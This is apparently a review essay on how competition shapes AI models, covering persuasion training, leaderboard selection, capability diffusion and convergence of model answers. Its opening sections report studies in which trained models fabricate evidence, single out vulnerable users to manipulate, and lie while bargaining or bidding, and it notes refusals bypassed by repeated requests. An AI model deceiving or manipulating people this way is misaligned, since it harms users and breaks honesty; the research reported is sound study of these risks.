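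In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade with no rival. The model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It received a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it invented some. They rewarded it mainly for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points and the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. With a juror who started at 50%, the trained model used false information in 73% of trials, compared with nearly all trials with the sceptical juror.

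A model can also learn to manipulate its users without an opponent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on simulated users' ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer that checks only average behaviour could easily miss this. The problem also occurs outside simulations, as user ratings contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

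In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over groceries, each with a private limit on the price it would accept. Training on profit made the models tougher but less honest bargainers, and when both sides trained, total welfare fell. Larger models were already fairly dishonest without this training. On a scale where 0 means outright lies, 2 is neutral and 4 is fully helpful, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit but the other side didn't know theirs. Despite this deception, the better-informed side usually got the worse deal.

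In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid against each other for a contract, and GPT-4o, as the client, chooses between them without seeing what they can really do. After a bidding session, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions. When deception was allowed, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 12% of contracts before this revision and 56% after it, and it also told more lies. But the agents had made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, even without permission to deceive, so the competition refined existing behavior. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no alternative can displace once it is common, but a single revision can't establish that.

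Competition may matter more once a developer tries to remove the dishonesty. Wei and colleagues deducted reward whenever their prosecutor model used a misaligned tactic, such as false evidence or threats. This cut the number of such tactics per trial by more than half, but training improved the model's persuasiveness by only about a quarter, compared with about three quarters or more without the penalty. Distorted evidence was harder to remove than coercion. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but hardly changed how often it used misaligned tactics. A developer without rivals could accept a less persuasive model, but one facing close competition might lose customers to a developer that did not apply the penalty.

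A developer can also refuse to let customers train its models for some purposes. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media ones. A campaign could still train an open-weight model, as El and Zou did.

### Competing for rank on a public leaderboard

Developers themselves compete for the approval of an anonymous audience. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a Chatbot Arena user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The votes determine each model's Elo score, a rating designed for chess. The voters resemble El and Zou's audience because they compare two texts without knowing who produced them and may never act on either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers' models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular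 on Chatbot Arena.

Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by D points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% of the vote, and the 56.2% in El and Zou's human check corresponds to a lead of about 43 points.

A developer can gain as much without improving any model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few preferred developers test several variants privately and publish only the best score. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. This works even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the developer publishes only the highest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed the advantage, and Meta, Google and Amazon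 were among those that benefited most during the period studied.

Selective publication misleads people who use the ranking to choose a model, though it doesn't make the model itself less honest. It also gives developers a reason to spend effort on extra variants that users never see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is therefore direct evidence of how competition for rank affects developers' reporting, but not of how it affects their models' values.

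### Markets in which honesty pays

El and Zou's shoppers choose a pitch but never receive the product, so they can't return it, review it, avoid the seller next time or sue. The losing seller can't expose a false claim either, whereas in Collina and colleagues' theorems the user is protected because a rival may gain by informing her. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

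In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that changing what a market pays for can reverse the outcome. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each earned 100 units of currency per answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a profitable agent, using another call to the model to randomly rewrite the copy's instructions.

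In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output cost one unit. Agents became much briefer, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because they stopped working through the problems, even though the market did not reward errors. Nobody told the agents the rules or how they were doing, so they could not have planned this.

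Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control that replaced agents at random, which El and Zou did not do. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may itself have favoured more careful work. If so, selection accounts for only about half of the improvement in the market that punished errors. Selection clearly caused the collapse in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens, since accuracy rose in the control.

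In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated trade in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Buyers learned an item's quality only after paying, then rated the seller. At the platform's fixed prices, a seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Ratings alone did not prevent fraud. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it.

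Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit, which a deceived buyer could claim for a fee of $1. If the buyer does so with probability q, a cheating seller with a deposit earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than an honest seller earns once q is above one quarter. The models were not retrained, but over five runs of each market, average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0, sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' benefit nearly doubled.

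The deposits seemed to work less well under competitive pressure. When the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war, there were 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without. When the messages were about higher platform fees or debt, sellers with deposits made almost no counterfeit sales. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war makes honesty less profitable by reducing margins, but the platform set the prices, so the messages did not change what sellers could earn. Counterfeit sales in the ratings-only market also dropped from 45.8 to below 10 in all the tests with messages, which suggests that the models responded strongly to the messages themselves. To find out whether liability keeps sellers honest in a real price war, researchers would have to let sellers set their own prices.

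## Which capabilities spread between developers, and how fast

When a developer releases a model that can do something new, its rivals can test it, hire people who worked on it, and try to build the same thing. The faster they succeed, the less the first developer gains from its lead, and the less any one developer can delay a capability by declining to build it.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

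Companies stay ahead for longer than models do, because a developer often replaces its own model in first place, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. Epoch AI's scores and release dates imply that OpenAI led continuously from 16 April to 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it. The median of seven weeks therefore measures how often the best model changes, but rivals may need much longer to catch up. Some of those changes may also reflect measurement error, since Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score, even one within the margin of error.

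The lead in AI capabilities has changed hands only among American companies. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a capability appears in an open-weight model, no developer can withdraw it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the older model's.

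The average difference in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points represent about seven months of progress, so four months is the low end of what Epoch AI's own data support.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a narrower comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Individual hacking skills may spread faster than the ability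 to combine them in a long attack, although AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking. But in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two comparisons give little reason to expect the gap to close soon, though they use different tests and so don't prove that it widened again.

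Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier depend heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas AISI's short tasks placed it five months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, attributes much of CAISI's result to its choice of benchmarks. It also criticises both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing programming in simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

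Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed that a single index can be a misleading measure of the gap between open and proprietary models. On Artificial Analysis's headline index, the gap had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Across 18 benchmarks, however, the average gap had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

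All these figures measure past lags. scaling01 distinguishes them in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* from the time a laggard will need to reach today's best model, which could be longer if the leader has just made an unusually large advance. AISI saw two of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its July result does not predict when open models will match them.

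The most serious omission from estimates of the gap between open and closed models is the models that developers keep to themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly do with their best ones. Suppose a closed developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open developer releases an equally capable model four months later, after holding it for one month. The measured gap is four months, but the closed developer had the capability nine months before the open one did. Epoch AI acknowledges that unreleased models make its estimate of the gap too low. It adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

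### Reasoning models and coding agents

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train such models largely by rewarding correct results. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. By the end of March, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released reasoning models too.

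The technique soon reached much smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 92.8%. The gap was wider on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the small model scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. So anyone with a good home computer could already run a model with part of R1's ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

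Rivals matched o1's performance much more slowly than they copied the idea. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A new method can also reopen a gap that was about to close. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with a composite score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but o1 had already surpassed GPT-4o by then.

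Coding agents spread in a similar way. They let a model read a programmer's files, run commands and correct its own mistakes over many steps. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, Google released Gemini CLI in June, and Alibaba released Qwen Code in July. Copying the product therefore took these companies about five months at most.

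It is harder to say when rivals matched the underlying skill. The analyst firm RedMonk considers the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025 a reasonable threshold for practical usefulness. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports RedMonk's view that open-weight models reached it in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of Claude Opus 4.8, then less than a month old. But on Epoch AI's general index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old.

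Both assessments could be right, since a model can be close to the frontier in coding and further behind in other areas. Interconnects expects open models to stay closest in coding, because developers can train on a lot of public code and automatically check whether a program works.

### How developers learn from each other

Capabilities spread most openly through published papers. Google's researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and DeepSeek has published several of its training methods. Developers can also learn from a successful product whose methods are secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because rivals put more effort into an approach once they know it works. Despite limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for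 predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, whether they move from OpenAI to a smaller rival such as Mistral or from a university to one of the richest companies. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could simply copy their rivals' methods, which suggests that those rivals have substantial secret knowledge. One participant in *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, a forum discussion, argues instead that there is little secret knowledge to bring, and that newcomers mainly need several months to assemble money, data and chips.

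Shared benchmarks spread goals more than methods. A high score shows other developers what is possible and gives their engineers a number to beat, which helps explain why capabilities with a well-known test spread quickly. Suppliers can also spread methods. Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers and publishes its own Nemotron models to encourage hardware sales. A firm that builds training tasks for one developer can offer similar tasks to others. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much suppliers contribute, because the contracts are private.

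Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has caused the most conflict. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked. @IT reports that in July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations against Chinese companies and suggested bans or sanctions.

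The accusers have a commercial interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success, and several Chinese labs deny it. Still, the amount of data could plausibly be large enough to have contributed to that success. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude, and notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

Even so, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a developer's computing needs only several-fold. That would not close the gap with Anthropic, which spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Reasoning models also need to learn by trial and error, and training on another model's answers cannot fully replace this. Zhipu's own experience probably matters too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* dates the first GLM model to March 2021, well before ChatGPT was available to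 distil.

Distillation, unlike the other channels, requires access to the model. A developer that keeps its best model private stops rivals from training on that model's outputs, but they can still hire its employees and learn from its papers.

### Falling prices

As capabilities spread, customers pay less for them. AISI compared older closed models with the open ones that had caught up with them. On hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. This comparison leaves out the harder tasks, for which customers might have good reason to pay more.

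Prices would probably fall somewhat even without competition, as chips and training methods improve, but a monopolist could keep more of the savings. The timing of some price cuts suggests that rivals force developers to pass savings on. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in response to new American open models.

Many customers choose the cheaper product. On OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many models, Chinese models' share of corporate usage rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures that @IT cites. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter is not representative, since most people who use Claude probably don't go through it.

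Low prices may eventually slow the spread of open models. Developers who publish their weights often have no clear way to recover training costs, and RedMonk suggests this may explain why some have stopped publishing them. Moonshot licensed Kimi K3 on stricter terms than Kimi K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

Frontier developers rarely reveal what they took from each other, but open-weight models leave a public record. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees linking each fine-tuned model to the model it was fine-tuned from.

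Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing models' metadata, such as their licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each model's description, gave more weight to rare ones, and calculated the similarity of each pair. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings (models with the same parent) generally resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

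If fine-tuning changed models at random, sibling models would usually resemble their parent more than each other. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. A child then shares eight traits with its parent, but two siblings have, on average, only 6.4 traits that neither has changed. If every child instead changes the same two traits in the same way, siblings share all ten traits with each other but only eight with their parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people who fine-tune models tend to change them in the same direction.

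Developers who fine-tune a model and change its licence tend to choose a more permissive one. About 15% of 320,065 fine-tuned models had a different licence from the model they were built on. Developers often replaced restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma, with ones that allow almost any use, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. But the same pattern would appear if developers picked a familiar licence without reading the original.

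Fine-tuned models also list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes overwhelmingly favour English. Their documentation is on average about half as long, and around 30% of derivative models have documentation with a notice that it was automatically generated. In terms of the Price equation, these are changes between a model and its successors, and they do not show that English-only or poorly documented models are copied more than others.

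A model's metadata may not match its behaviour. A developer may label a model as English-only because the new training data was in English, even though it can still write French. Sibling models may also look alike partly because the same software filled in their descriptions, or because they all carry a tag naming their parent. The study therefore shows that developers make similar changes to what they declare about their models, but it can't show whether the models inherit a tendency to flatter users or take risks.

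### Whether technology follows its own path

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, argued in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* that people have little control over which technologies they develop. On this view, once the techniques an invention depends on exist, somebody soon builds it if it is useful enough. Inventors often reach the same result independently, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone. A developer that refuses to automate a job would then affect who automates it, and perhaps when, but not whether it is automated. Barnett, who expects customers and regulation to shape AI values more than developers do, is one of the company's founders.

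The rapid spread of reasoning models fits this claim, but it may partly reflect copying rather than independent discovery. The best evidence of independent progress is that DeepSeek published GRPO, a training method it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek was therefore already working on some of the necessary techniques. However, R1 came out after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so it is impossible to know how long DeepSeek would have needed without that example.

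Developers can affect when capabilities spread. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security controls. American developers have also held back models or limited who could use them. A determinist can reply that such delays are too short to alter the path of technology. Evidence that developers can alter that path would be a profitable capability that several of them could build but all left alone for years.

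A short delay can still matter to people at risk. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A few extra weeks may let a software maker repair more flaws before attackers can download such a model. Governments can also affect timing. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of US chip export controls.

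Developers also seem to choose the form in which a capability reaches the public. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and later returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Meta went from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Competition influenced some of these decisions. Baidu, for example, cited DeepSeek's success when it abandoned its commitment to closed models. But developers facing similar pressures chose differently, and their choice determines whether anyone can later monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Determinism is therefore more convincing about what AI will be able to do than about who will control it or what values it will have.

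### Whether safety methods spread as quickly

Developers have good reason to copy capabilities that attract paying customers and raise benchmark scores. Safety methods that do neither may well spread more slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but researchers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

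These results are weak evidence about how fast safety methods spread, because releasing a model openly rules out some of those methods. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer can no longer monitor requests or ban users, even if it knows exactly how to do both. A fair comparison would include only closed models, or only safety methods built into the weights.

Some safety methods also spread quickly because they improve the product. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems pursue what people want, and it became standard once developers found that it made chatbots more useful. How fast a method spreads may therefore depend on whether it improves the product enough to justify its cost, rather than on whether it serves capability or safety.

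To test this, researchers could record when each method was first published, when each developer adopted it, what it cost, how it affected sales and whether a popular benchmark measures it. If safety methods took longer to spread than capabilities with similar costs and commercial benefits, safety itself would seem to be at a disadvantage. Researchers could also apply Epoch AI's procedure for measuring lags to a fixed set of safety tests and compare the results with the lags in capabilities. For example, the best open models might match the capabilities of closed models from four months earlier but resist misuse only as well as those from 18 months earlier.

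Anyone tracking how a practice spreads would also need to know why developers adopted it. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for security testing. But according to RedMonk's analysis in @IT, developers in general are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and their reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial considerations.

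## Whether models share values, and whether those match their makers' stated aims

Rival developers' models now have similar skills, but equally skilled models can have very different values. Values are harder to compare than skills because most questions about values have no agreed answer. Several researchers have started with the simpler question of how similar models' answers are when many answers would be equally good.

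### Similar answers to open questions

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to give one-word replies to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word". Each model answered each request up to eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and Sahara 99% of the deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

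To compare models, Parikh calculates how unlikely each one's answers are, given what the others say. If the other models gave an answer n times out of N, and V different answers occur in the category, the answer's surprisal in bits is

−log₂[(n + 1)/(N + V)].

If the other 104 models give 832 answers to "Name a tree", naming ten different trees, with 790 oaks and 20 maples, one is added to each tree's count before scoring. Oak then scores log₂(842/791), or 0.09 bits, and maple scores log₂(842/21), or 5.3 bits. A model that answers oak seven times and maple once averages 0.74 bits. Each extra bit means a model's answers are about half as likely among the other models. Averaged over all categories, scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

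Models from American frontier developers averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese developers 1.59, so the two groups are about equally conventional. The small group of models that hobbyists and others had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50. Models that avoid the most common answer mostly give the same alternative. For example, when they name a condiment other than ketchup, they name mustard 91% of the time.

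People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data from American students who listed examples of each category around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of students began their list of trees with oak, and 14% began their list of fruits with orange, which the models named 3 times in 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. The comparison is rough because students and models had different tasks. But when Parikh counted each model once, like each student, the figures were still 75% for models and 34% for students in the 14 categories with enough data.

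If competition were making models more alike, newer models' answers should be closer to the common ones. In four of six families they are, according to these surprisal scores from Parikh's census.

| Family | Early model | Later model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-5: 1.47 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.1 Pro: 1.34 | 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | 4.7: 1.20 |
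| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | 3.5 122B: 1.35 | 3.8 (largest): 1.20 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3, March 2025: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23 | V4 Pro: 1.81 |

Claude's return towards unusual answers is uneven, since Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35. Across all six families, the trend becomes too weak to distinguish from chance once Parikh compares models of similar size. Technical changes, such as reasoning before answering, may also explain part of the decline. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning. Parikh used Claude models, which are among the subjects, to help write the analysis code and edit the text, but the transcripts and scripts are public.

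Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a similar pattern in longer answers. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had each model answer each one 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Some models even shared whole phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

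Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these scores mean. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs and found a median similarity of about 0.7, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. Some convergence remains under this stricter comparison, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much similarity is normal. Parikh's census avoids the dispute about embeddings because it matches single words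 exactly.

The two teams also disagree about how varied the models' metaphors for time are. Jiang and colleagues described the answers of 25 models as two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the images in 750 new answers, some of which contained several. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. These results correct the two-cluster description, but the models still do not look very original. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

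Users can get more variety by changing the prompt, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, but perhaps not much more. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Asking several assistants for ideas may therefore add little to asking one.

### What fine-tuning reveals, amplifies and fails to introduce

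The similarity between models could come from the text that all developers use for pretraining, or from the way they turn a base model into an assistant. Word frequency alone does not explain it. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models named potatoes in only 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable".

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) first examined OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made them only slightly more similar.

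The researchers then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught it the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", but none were about the five test subjects: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured a particular image for four of the five. The fine-tuning data contained none of those images, so the preferences almost certainly came from pretraining, and fine-tuning revealed them.

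In the next experiment, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each subject to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most frequent image for that subject, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then wrote. When it used the sixth most frequent image, the figure was 1% to 12%. The model did not start using images it had never produced before. For example, it still compared time to a river after training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich.

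Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens that conclusion, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time were enough to teach it to the model. Commercial fine-tuning sets are vastly larger, so the same pattern could easily recur seven times in them. The experiments also used only one small model, but they do support the narrower claim that a developer needs far less data to strengthen a habit than to create one.

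Base models can show the same preferences without any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's metaphors for time compared it to a river, while 85% of OLMo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Models from separate developers had therefore acquired similar, though not identical, preferences in pretraining.

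Parikh's results for OLMo 3.1 32B support the same conclusion. In 68% of categories, the base model already gave the panel's favourite a higher probability than the other most popular answers. Supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but the model gave the favourite in 54% of its answers afterwards, up from 23%. Part of that rise only reflects learning to answer questions at all.

OLMo's preference for the word "serendipity" seems to come from fine-tuning. The base model never produced it in 199 attempts to pick a word, while the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. The word is rare in the fine-tuning data, but some examples include an invented tool that supplies random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. An AI model wrote those examples and may have passed its habit on to OLMo. Parikh presents this as a correlation, and only an experiment that removed the examples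 could confirm that they caused the preference.

Automatic scoring could also push models towards the same answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item, and found that the models developers use to score answers match people's judgements less well where tastes differ. A developer that trains on such scores will have trouble rewarding an answer that a minority would love.

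Still, developers can avoid uniform answers even when their models share pretraining text. DeepSeek V3.2 was built from the same base model as the March 2025 version of V3, yet its surprisal is twice as high. The difference must come from later training, which mostly made V3.2 give a wider range of answers.

### Choices that put values in conflict

If two models both say "oak" when asked to name a tree, that is weak evidence that they share values, because the choice has no consequences and requires no trade-off. Two people who both think first of an oak may vote for opposing parties. Even a model that names honesty as a virtue may mislead a customer. Researchers learn more about values from tests that make a model sacrifice one good thing for another.

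The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* shows how models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rank people, companies and countries. The center's researchers give a model two names, and it must choose, for example, which person it trusts more "to do the right thing" or which country it would rather see gain influence. They present each pair in both orders, in case the model favours whichever name comes first, and convert the choices into Elo scores. According to Parikh, who discusses the dashboard, the models' rankings are nearly identical.

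This is better evidence of shared values than a shared tree, because a preference for one company over another could affect a recommendation. But people seldom make a chatbot choose between two countries, and a model that ranks one lower may still treat users from both equally well. The researchers also discard refusals, so if a model declines most comparisons between people, its ranking depends on the few it accepts.

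*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas that people had described in four Reddit advice forums. In one, the writer could move to a city for fulfilment or stay in a small town for stability. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and two of the researchers accepted 92% of a sample of 800 labels. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose an option. The researchers calculated how often each model preferred one value to another when the two conflicted.

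All three models consistently prioritized exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged, so order does not explain the bias. The resulting advice is not necessarily bad, because some people who ask strangers may need encouragement to leave. However, if someone asks all three models whether to take a job far from a close friend, each is likely to encourage them to go. A bias shared by all providers would undermine the market alignment condition, which relies on their biases cancelling out.

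In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models. They used AI models to write over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, an employee about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model has to choose between following the instruction and helping the company make a sound decision.

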